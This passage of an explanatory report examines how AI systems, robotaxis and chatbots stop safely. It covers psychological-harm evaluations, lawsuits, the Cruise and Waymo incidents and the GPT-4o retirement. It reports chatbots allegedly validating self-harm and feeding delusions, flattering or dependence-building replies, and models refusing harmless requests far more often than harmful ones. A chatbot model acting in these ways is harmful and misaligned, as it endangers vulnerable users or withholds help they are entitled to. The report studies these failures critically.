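The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, while the other two were. Some individual conversations showed much larger gaps than the averages. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower than GPT-4o for safe advice. A newer model can therefore be safer for one vulnerable user and less safe for another. However, the scripted user sends the same next message whatever the model replies, so the scores measure the replies and not their effect on a person.

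In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicide, psychosis and homicide, to create 2,160 scenarios in which a simulated user's condition worsens in clinically recognised stages. They ran each scenario with four models. A language model judged that 37% of the replies it classified made further harm more likely. The researchers built every scenario around a crisis, so this figure does not estimate how often chatbots harm people. The judge was also given each reply without the earlier conversation, a strange choice in a study that criticises other tests for ignoring how harm develops over many turns.

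### Allegations in court

Several families allege that chatbots have already caused psychological harm. The chat logs they cite can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is harder to tell from them whether the chatbot caused the harm.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT was not a direct cause and blamed "unauthorized, unintended, and improper use". In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards may weaken over long conversations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, an overview of the suits against OpenAI online in November 2026, mentions no ruling in the case.

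Arguing that a use was unintended may help a company in court, but it does little to show that its system is safe. The OECD's principle covers foreseeable misuse, and a company can foresee that unhappy teenagers will confide in a chatbot.

Two further suits allege that ChatGPT fed the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit for Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the one for his mother's. The ruling did not decide what caused either death. A California court has consolidated the mother's case with a dozen others.

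The newest of these cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death over three months and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) described the suit in October, when it was new.

### Measuring the replies instead

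A developer can't see whether Daniel is lonelier than he would have been, but it can see what its model writes to him. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose to monitor that. The researchers, all at Microsoft, chose eight behaviours that have a plausible path to psychological harm and that a single reply can reveal. In four of them the model makes a false claim to be like a person:

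- it claims to be conscious
- it claims a human past, such as a childhood or a former job
- it claims a body or physical sensations
- it claims real emotions or personal desires.

The other four concern how the model deals with the user:

- it presents the user's continued attention as meeting its own emotional needs
- it presents itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them
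- it promises to agree with the user whatever happens
- it helps the user invade somebody else's privacy.

To train a detector, Akpinar and colleagues provoked these behaviours in several models and had other models label the resulting 47,062 replies. In the best version, a classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then confirms or rejects them. On a separate set of replies labelled by a person, 86% of the detector's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the actual cases (averaged over the eight behaviours). It was weakest on claims of emotion.

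The team then ran the detector on a collection of real chats with people who showed signs of delusion, and it flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies. The flags came in clusters. If one reply played on the user's attachment, the next was about seven times as likely to do so as an average reply. This supports looking for patterns over weeks instead of reacting to a single "I missed you".

In a broad sample of ordinary chats, the detector flagged 1.5% of replies. The paper gives only 0.4% for the language model alone, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure because the detector flags a reply only when that model also flags it. One of the two figures is probably wrong.

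Akpinar and colleagues state that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that nobody has yet shown which patterns of flags predict bad outcomes. If Daniel's chatbot writes "I missed you" every night, the record will look the same whether he is thriving or has stopped seeing people. The absence of flags does not prove safety either, because the eight behaviours do not include failing to notice that someone is suicidal, which is central to the Raine and Habib cases.

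Role-play is another gap. The researchers excluded it from the training data, but 68% of the chat sessions donated in the 2025 survey of Character.AI users contained romantic or intimate role-play. When the team tested replies from Replika, the language model alone flagged 26.7% of them for claiming to have a body, apparently mostly because of stage directions such as a character taking the user's hand. One cannot tell from the reply whether a user like Daniel reads such a line as fiction.

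A detector of this kind also gives developers an incentive to fix only what it measures. A developer could train a model never to claim that it missed Daniel, and the model might still keep him at home every evening by being patient, funny and available. To detect this, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare what happens in their lives with what the detector flagged, which Akpinar and colleagues name as the most important next step.

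## Ways of stopping and safe states

A detector that flags a chatbot's reply as harmful is useful only if the flag triggers some action. The developer can have the chatbot withhold the reply, bring in a person, or continue with some features switched off. Designers of cars, aircraft and medical machines face much the same choice when a part fails. They have terms for these options but have not always agreed on what the terms mean.

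### Four ways to respond to a fault

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed how car engineers use these words and proposed definitions that fit together. A **safe state** is a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". It can be a state in which the system is working or one in which it has stopped. Stolte and colleagues therefore ask two things about a system with a given combination of faults f, and they combine the answers in a number o(f):

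- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped providing its function
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

If the function continues, they also compare the system's performance with its nominal performance, which is the performance expected without faults. This gives four terms.

| Term | o(f) | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
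| **Fail-operational** | 1 | At least nominal | A second steering motor takes over completely |
| **Fail-degraded** | 1 | Below nominal | A damaged engine still gets the car home at reduced speed |
| **Fail-safe** | 0 | None | The car pulls over and parks |
| **Fail-unsafe** | −1 | Irrelevant | The car is moving and nothing can steer it |

After the same fault, a component and the system that contains it can fall into different categories. Suppose two electric motors steer a car's front wheels, and steering in normal driving takes up to 100 units of force. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism makes it go slack so that it cannot push the wheels the wrong way. Motor A is therefore fail-safe. If motor B can supply 100 units alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only 60, the steering is fail-degraded if that is enough to drive safely and fail-unsafe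 if it is not.

A label also holds only for the faults someone has examined. Steering that survives the loss of one motor may not survive the loss of both. A system with 20 possible faults has more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of them, and one combination the designers missed is enough to invalidate a label given to the whole system. Stolte and colleagues admit that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least".

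Earlier authors used the same words differently. Some used "fail-operational" for a system that carries on as normal after a failure. Others used it for a system that keeps just enough function to reach a defined state and then stops, and Kopetz, who wrote about real-time computing, required only a minimal level of service. Avižienis and colleagues called a system "fail-safe" if all its failures are minor. Möller and Hansson called that property "safe fail" and kept "fail-safe" for systems designed not to fail. A carmaker that orders "fail-operational" steering should therefore find out whether the supplier means steering that works for the rest of the trip or only until the car reaches the roadside.

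The taxonomy doesn't fully cover AI failures, because a learned model can misread a scene even when nothing is broken. The taxonomy treats faults as separate, identifiable things, and it assumes that the specification is adequate and that the designers have considered what their technology can't do.

### From detection to restart

To stop safely, a system must first detect that something is wrong. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent systems, distinguishes problems that are easy to detect from those that are hard. Software can spot a damaged camera by counting defective pixels, but a speech recogniser would find it much harder to detect that the user is speaking the wrong language. Designers can also check a model's output, for example by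 comparing the objects it detects in one video frame with those in earlier frames, or by adding a sensor that fails in a different way. A robot that doesn't recognise glass can have a pressure sensor that stops it when it meets resistance.

The system then has to choose a fallback. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend bridging a brief, isolated failure if the risk is manageable, and going to a fail-safe state if it is not. In their example, a car's object detector becomes too uncertain to locate an obstacle. The car may rely on the last known distance if that is large enough for its speed, and should otherwise brake. At 50 km/h a car covers about 7 metres in half a second, so it can safely wait that long for a better reading if the obstacle is 60 metres away, but not if it is 10 metres away. In their catalogue, they ask designers to make such choices in advance, with a table that pairs every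 class of error with a fallback and sets the point at which the system must stop instead of bridging.

Carrying out the fallback takes time and can itself hurt people, so the catalogue also includes an entry for the maximum damage that designers would accept during the transition. Stolte and colleagues describe an arrangement called Safe Halt. The main driving software plans an emergency path alongside its normal route. If that software fails, a separate system follows the emergency path, using its own obstacle detection to set the speed. A selector decides which of the two controls the car, and it has to be fail-operational because neither can control the car without it. The car as a whole can then be fail-safe even if the main software is fail-unsafe. But because the emergency path comes from the software that later fails, the arrangement works only if the path was sound when it was planned.

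Reaching a safe state is of little use if the system leaves it too soon. Two textbooks that Stolte and colleagues cite require a fail-safe system to remain in its safe state until somebody takes an additional step, such as an external reset. China's new national standard for automated driving has such a rule, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation. If the person in the car fails to take over when asked, the car stops itself, and automated driving becomes available again only after somebody restarts the powertrain. The fault may remain after a restart, so a proper check would look for the cause before the car moves.

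### What "off" does

Some machines can reach a safe state simply by switching off. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose sensors fail, and contrast it with a moving driverless car, which may have to slow down gradually and warn others. An aircraft in flight or a ventilator in use cannot simply switch off either.

| Machine | If it switches off at once | A safe state | How long some function must continue |
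|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | It stands still on the carpet | Off | No time at all |
| Moving car | It rolls on without steering or brakes | Stopped, away from traffic | Seconds to minutes |
| Aircraft in flight | It can no longer hold its course or height | Parked on the ground | Until it has landed, perhaps hours |
| Ventilator | A patient who can't breathe unaided begins to suffocate | Running, or off once other help has taken over | Until another machine or a person takes over |

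A fail-safe machine often needs parts that are better than fail-safe, for the reason given in the last column. A car that brakes gently from 50 km/h, slowing by 2 metres per second each second, takes about seven seconds and 48 metres to stop. During that time, its brakes and steering must work at least well enough to keep it on the road.

For the ventilator, while the patient depends on the machine and nobody is at the bedside, no fault combination can have o(f) = 0. Either the machine continues to move air, perhaps less well, or the patient is in danger. "Fail-safe" then does not apply, and every fault the designers want the machine to survive must leave it fail-operational or fail-degraded. TAILOR's order of priority, in which a system functions as far as safety allows, provides no separate guidance here because keeping the ventilator running is the safety requirement.

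A machine with no safe off state can still have parts that are safe to switch off. Suppose a learned model adjusts a ventilator's pressure from minute to minute. The ventilator has to keep running, but if the model begins to produce implausible settings, a simple controller can disconnect the model and hold the pressure at a value that a doctor chose beforehand. An autopilot can also be switched off safely when there are alert pilots to take the controls. When a machine has no safe off state, it therefore makes sense to confine the learned part to a role that something simpler can take over.

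### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The woman had been crossing the road against a pedestrian signal, and a Nissan with a human driver was travelling in the lane next to the robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

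| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing while the robotaxi approaches at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the car has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends steering and braking commands |
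| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Its wheels slip, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi would have avoided the collision if it had braked when the woman entered its lane. Its behaviour after stopping is the part of the crash relevant to safe states. At 1.78 seconds it had stopped, but it stayed still for only a twentieth of a second before moving off with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and came to rest with a rear tyre on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

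The car's body hid the woman from its laser sensors, and the collision software reported a side impact. As Koopman (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car asked remote staff in Arizona for guidance but did not wait for an answer. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The software never recognised that a person was trapped. Her body resisted the car's movement and made the wheels slip, which triggered a general safeguard against loss of control that slowed the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

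The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so under Stolte and colleagues' definitions there was no fault to tolerate, and none of the four labels strictly applies. Their definition of a safe state still applies, and a car moving with a person beneath it is clearly not in a safe state.

Koopman's account depends on a partly redacted report that Cruise paid for, and he advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light. This makes the evidence about the dragging stronger, because the report acknowledges that an alert human driver would have known of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The reason Cruise designed its cars to pull over at once is less certain, but Koopman suggests it may be that officials and residents had complained for months about robotaxis blocking the road.

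### Minimal compared with what?

The robotaxi was trying to reach a **minimal risk condition**, the stopped or parked state used when an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman calls the term "at best, a relative statement". The condition should carry less risk than completing the trip, but not necessarily the least risk available. At 1.78 seconds, the better option was for the car to stay where it was.

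Suppose, for illustration, that standing in the traffic lane for five minutes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a grave injury, and that pulling over will gravely injure anyone trapped under the car. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped there is below 1 in 1,000. The robotaxi had just hit something that its software was programmed to presume was a person, so the chance was far higher. It could also have waited ten seconds for the remote staff, which on these numbers would have added a risk of about 1 in 30,000. Koopman's rule is that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be underneath it.

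Standards bodies have disagreed over whether a minimal risk condition is safe. Stolte and colleagues cite a draft ISO standard that equates it with a safe state and an ISO technical report that distinguishes the two. They side with the report because the condition is the state a vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to, and the remaining risk may be too high. They also acknowledge that their Safe Halt example presumes a proof that the chosen stopping place is safe, and that nobody has yet worked out how to provide such a proof.

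A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. The drafts used the phrase "mitigated risk condition", which means only that the risk has fallen. In April, the engineering body SAE noted in a proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the draft required a report when a vehicle failed to reach such a condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with others on the way. A pull-over like Cruise's would have counted as a success under that requirement, although the injury would presumably have had to be reported under another.

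Staying put can also cause harm, so the Cruise crash does not show that a car should always do so. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping, or stopping in a bad place, caused the trouble. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In the same city in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual fallback assumes that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Stolte and colleagues similarly say that one can judge whether a state is safe only by considering neighbouring systems, such as other road users.

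The paper is better as a list of problems than as a measure of them. It describes the incidents as a small sample and notes that companies and public bodies report them inconsistently. It doesn't compare them with the number of times a stop prevented a crash, so it can't show that stopping does more harm than good. It also says a pedestrian was pinned under a tyre because an automated vehicle stopped suddenly. This appears to be the Cruise crash. If so, Koopman's timeline contradicts the paper's account, because the pedestrian was dragged when the car moved again after stopping.

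The proposed remedy is to let people near the car influence what it does. A car could follow a police officer's gestures, or a spoken instruction to pull over further along. One cited system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but this was under controlled conditions, without the smoke and bad weather of a real emergency. Remote staff can also help, but only if the car waits for them.

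### Refusal and handover

A language model can stop by refusing. If someone asks for help with a poison, the model declines, and usually nothing further happens. Like a fail-safe car, the model gives up its function to avoid a harm, but the comparison is loose because a dangerous request is not a fault in the model.

As with the ventilator, "off" is sometimes unsafe. Suppose a father writes that his daughter has swallowed some of his heart tablets, and asks how many would be dangerous. A model that refuses because the question concerns lethal doses leaves him without help when minutes may matter. A full answer, with a table of doses, could help a poisoner. The model can instead give him what he needs without the table, by telling him to ring the emergency services or a poisons centre immediately, have the packet ready, and say how many tablets are missing. In Stolte and colleagues' terms,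 this safe partial answer is closer to fail-degraded than to fail-safe.

Wrongful refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, can easily outnumber justified ones when harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones makes 950 justified refusals and 19,980 wrongful ones. About 95% of its refusals are then mistakes, even though both error rates seem low. A test made up of innocent questions that sound dangerous will produce a much higher rate of wrongful refusals than ordinary traffic would, so a published rate means little without a description of the questions.

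This is one reason to move away from a simple choice between complying and refusing. OpenAI announced such a change with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company rewarded answers that were as helpful as possible within its safety rules, instead of training the model mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable. The approach suits questions with both innocent and harmful uses, where the asker's intention is hard to guess and a general answer serves most people well.

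Partial answers also have risks. Someone with bad intentions may combine several of them. An honest user may mistake a partial answer for a complete one, like the family doctor who received a discharge letter without the penicillin allergy. Poretschkin and colleagues write that if a system continues to run after an error, it should report the error to the user where reasonably feasible. By the same reasoning, a model that deliberately leaves something out should usually indicate that its answer is incomplete, even if it can't reveal what is missing.

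The other common fallback is to hand over to a person, which Poretschkin and colleagues accept as a way to reach a fail-safe state. This works only if somebody is free to take over, as with a model that passes doubtful scans to a doctor. That person also has to understand the situation in time, but Cruise's remote staff connected when the car was already moving. A chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager a helpline number and ends the conversation has not yet handed him over to anybody, because he may not ring. A better design would keep the chatbot talking to him, within narrower limits, until a person has responded. This costs more because somebody has to be on duty.

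### Stop controls and fail-safe plans in EU law

The European Union's AI Act covers stopping in its rules for high-risk systems. This category includes certain sensitive uses, such as medical devices and recruitment, but excludes many ordinary chatbots. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

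The AI Act's *Recital 75* calls for technical and organisational measures against errors, faults and unexpected situations. These may include mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation (fail-safe plans)" when certain anomalies occur or when the system operates outside predetermined boundaries. The recital is part of the Act's introductory text, which explains the law's purpose but creates no duties by itself.

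The two provisions cover different parts of the problem. A stop button depends on a person who notices the trouble in time, and nobody could have pressed one in the twentieth of a second before the Cruise car moved off. An automatic mechanism can act that fast, but only on anomalies that it detects, and the Cruise software had classified the collision wrongly. (Cars come mostly under separate vehicle rules, so the comparison only illustrates the point.)

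The recital's example of interrupting operation also doesn't suit every machine. It is right for a robot vacuum but not for a ventilator in use. The wording allows for this difference, since the recital presents interruption as only one possible measure and Article 14 specifies a halt "in a safe state". A stop button that cut a ventilator's power would hardly meet that standard. A compliant button might sound an alarm, keep the patient breathing at fixed settings, and shut the machine down only after a nurse had confirmed that another ventilator was running.

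## The consequences of stopping

A nurse can deal with one ventilator that sounds its alarm and falls back on fixed settings. If every ventilator in the hospital did this at once, there would not be enough nurses, even though each machine had behaved correctly. Whether a stop is safe depends partly on how many other units stop at the same time and how long they stay stopped. A designer who examines only one machine can easily miss this.

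A stop can hurt people in or near the system, such as a passenger whose car halts on a motorway. It can hurt others who share the infrastructure, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind that car. It can also hurt people who depend on the system and may be far away when it stops, such as a night worker who sold her car because robotaxis were cheap. It helps to consider these groups separately because protecting one can harm another. A car that waits at a junction while its path is uncertain may protect its passenger but delay an ambulance.

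### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up.

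Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. The following timeline draws on all three sources.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark |
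| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
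| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, incorrectly reports these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage does not account for how long the cars were stopped, so a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove away would count among the 96%. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to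 disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One tram or bus waited 41 minutes behind a stalled car. The city reported no injuries from the stoppages, but it did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. It also acknowledged that its records could not fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout.

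The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence, since the cars behaved as Waymo had designed them to. But that design included waiting in the road, which worked only as long as someone answered promptly.

### How a harmless check can stall a fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 800 robotaxis share ten remote assistants, who each take two minutes to answer a request. Together, the assistants can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour, and most cars get an answer quickly.

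In a blackout, each moving car sends an assistant one request an hour. This is still a minor nuisance for any one car, because an available assistant would need only two minutes to handle it. But the fleet as a whole sends up to 800 requests an hour, far more than the assistants can answer.

The queue does not grow forever, because a stalled car makes no new requests. Let N be the number of cars, r the number of requests per hour from each moving car, and c the number of requests the assistants can answer in an hour. The number of stalled cars, S, levels off when new requests match answers, so

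(N − S) × r = c, and S = N − c/r = 800 − 300/1 = 500.

At that point 500 of the 800 cars are standing still, and the average wait is 500/300 hours, or an hour and 40 minutes. The backlog grows quickly, reaching nearly 200 cars after half an hour and about 316 after an hour. If the power returns after an hour but the stalled cars still have to wait for an answer, the last of them will be stuck for slightly more than another hour (316/300 hours).

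With 27 assistants, the team could only just keep up. Ten would also be enough if the cars asked for help only once every three hours. A small change in the software's caution or in staffing can therefore determine whether the fleet keeps moving, and a test with one car would not show this.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The number on duty that evening is unknown, as is how often each car requested help, so the calculation can't be repeated with real figures.

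The delays were probably worse than a simple queue would produce. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a blocked car also asks for help, one late answer leads to more requests. Smith suspects that companies also lack good systems for prioritizing requests, which would lengthen the delays further.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert so that the company can respond faster. At the March hearing, a company manager conceded that Waymo "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In May, at the request of the regulator's staff, Waymo submitted more information on how it protects riders during disruptions, according to a CPUC letter (2026).

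These remedies suit blackouts better than other emergencies. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about nine in the evening, people in Wuhan, China, began reporting that robotaxis had stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu. Police said preliminary findings pointed to a "system malfunction" that had halted more than 100 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The newspaper put the city's fleet at hundreds of cars. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* put it at more than 1,000, so the stoppage may have affected about a tenth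 of the fleet or a much larger share.

The passengers were in more obvious danger this time because some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and a few stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone.

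Police reported no injuries after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site 100 days later, describes several rear-end collisions. Both accounts can be true if nobody was hurt. The article says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, so each followed its "minimal risk" strategy and stopped where it was. It gives no source for this explanation, and there seems to be no final official finding to confirm it.

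If the explanation is right, the cars stopped together because they all relied on the same connection, which engineers call a common-cause failure. More remote assistants might have kept the San Francisco fleet moving, but they would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars could not reach them. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith had raised the possibility that a power cut could also take down wireless communications.

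Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan, and most of the cars were still parked under covers in July. By then, Chinese officials had finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving. It requires a car that loses its connection or its remote help to respond sensibly using its own systems. A car that could reach the hard shoulder unaided would have spared its passengers the wait in the middle lane. However, a hundred cars heading for the same shoulder might have blocked it, so this fallback also needs to be tested with many cars at once.

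### People who depend on a service

In both cities, most people could still travel another way. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that also consider the possibility that many people will depend on automated vehicles. If many households gave up their cars because robotaxis were good enough, they would need the robotaxis most in an evacuation, when roads, power and communications are most likely to fail.

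People already depend on AI systems enough to make it harder to decide when to stop them. A Waymo manager told the San Francisco hearing that the company had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. Continuing those trips also kept cars on streets where they could get stuck. One formal definition of safe shutdown requires that stopping a system cause no expected loss, a condition that a service people depend on will rarely meet.

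The loss can be emotional as well as practical. The best-documented example is the loss of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people used in ChatGPT for work, companionship or both. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, takes the dates from OpenAI's records. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, when most users lost access to GPT-4o. After protests, OpenAI restored it as an option within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, although developers could still use an older version through OpenAI's programming interface.

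### What users wrote about GPT-4o

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the August protest through 1,482 English posts that appeared on X over nine days with the hashtag #Keep4o. Two researchers sorted the posts by theme. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for tasks such as creative work, and 6% did both. For some users, the replacement could not continue the relationship, even within the same app. One wrote of a companion called Rui that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

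Lai also examined how people wrote about losing the choice of model. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also appealed to rights, choice or consent, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing that choice. Lai concludes that the loss of choice was a "key catalyst" that turned private complaints into a collective protest. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only 31 posts used the strongest words, and somebody who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights.

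Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the value of a long relationship with it, the inadequacy of the replacement, and doubts about whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Wu concludes that a technically newer version may not effectively replace the older one for its users.

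Both studies drew on people who had joined a protest, so they can't show how common this grief was among all ChatGPT users. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. They are good evidence of distress, but lasting psychological harm is harder to establish, because nobody compared these users' well-being months later with what it would have been if OpenAI had kept the model.

### The case for withdrawal and the case against

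OpenAI had reasons to want people to move on from GPT-4o. In April 2025 it rolled back an update that had made the model too flattering and agreeable, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In Keeman and Keeman's simulated crises, GPT-4o also recognised danger less well on average than two later models.

Delaying a withdrawal also has drawbacks. If attachment deepens with use, each extra month makes the withdrawal harder for existing users and allows new ones to become attached. The grief behind users' protests is poor evidence, on its own, that they had become too dependent, since people also grieve when a good friend moves away, even if the friendship was healthy.

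However, some users wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression. If they were right, its sudden removal took support away from people who might have had little else. A successor that is safer on average may be worse for a particular person, as GPT-5-mini was in the simulated conversation about panic attacks. People who used the model only for work, and had no unhealthy attachment to it, lost prompts and routines that they had spent months refining.

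Many of the objections are to how OpenAI withdrew the model, so one can accept that a company should retire a model that encourages dependence and still think the August removal was a mistake. Removing a model overnight makes sense when the danger of continued use outweighs the shock to users, as may have been true of the flattering update. It is harder to defend for a model that OpenAI then restored for another six months.

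The case is harder when a user benefits from the old model and has no adequate substitute. Better notice would reduce that person's loss but not remove it. The company would have to compare the loss with the harm the model does to others, and it has little evidence about either.

### Designing an ending

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people in five Reddit communities described losing AI companions. Users who saw the companion as very human tended to grieve intensely. Users who believed the change could be undone often got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. The researchers consider an ending essential in many cases, but they want companies to design it.

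They propose four principles, each with a prototype:

- **Closure:** the user knows from the start that the companion will end. In the prototype, the companion is a cloud with a built-in life cycle.
- **Restoration:** the companion helps the user work towards goals in their own life, so that they don't dwell only on the loss.
- **Practice:** role-play has clear limits and a label that marks it as fiction.
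- **Relatedness:** the user leaves with social skills that they can use with other people.

The researchers offer the prototypes as a starting point for discussion, so it is still unclear whether they would reduce grief. The first principle would also be hard to apply to someone already attached to a companion with no announced end.

Lai suggests other ways to soften an ending, including archives, continued access to the old model, and carrying parts of a relationship over to a new one. Continued access may conflict with closure. OpenAI's reversal in August gave people time to adjust, but it also showed that protest could bring the model back, which may have encouraged some of them to wait for another reversal in February. A fixed final date, announced when access is extended, would give people time without leaving them unsure whether the model will really be retired.

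### What a plan for stopping must contain

San Francisco wants California to require emergency plans from every robotaxi operator, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Operators would consult the city's emergency services and rehearse the plans with them. A good plan would settle at least five matters, most of which apply to chatbots as well as cars.

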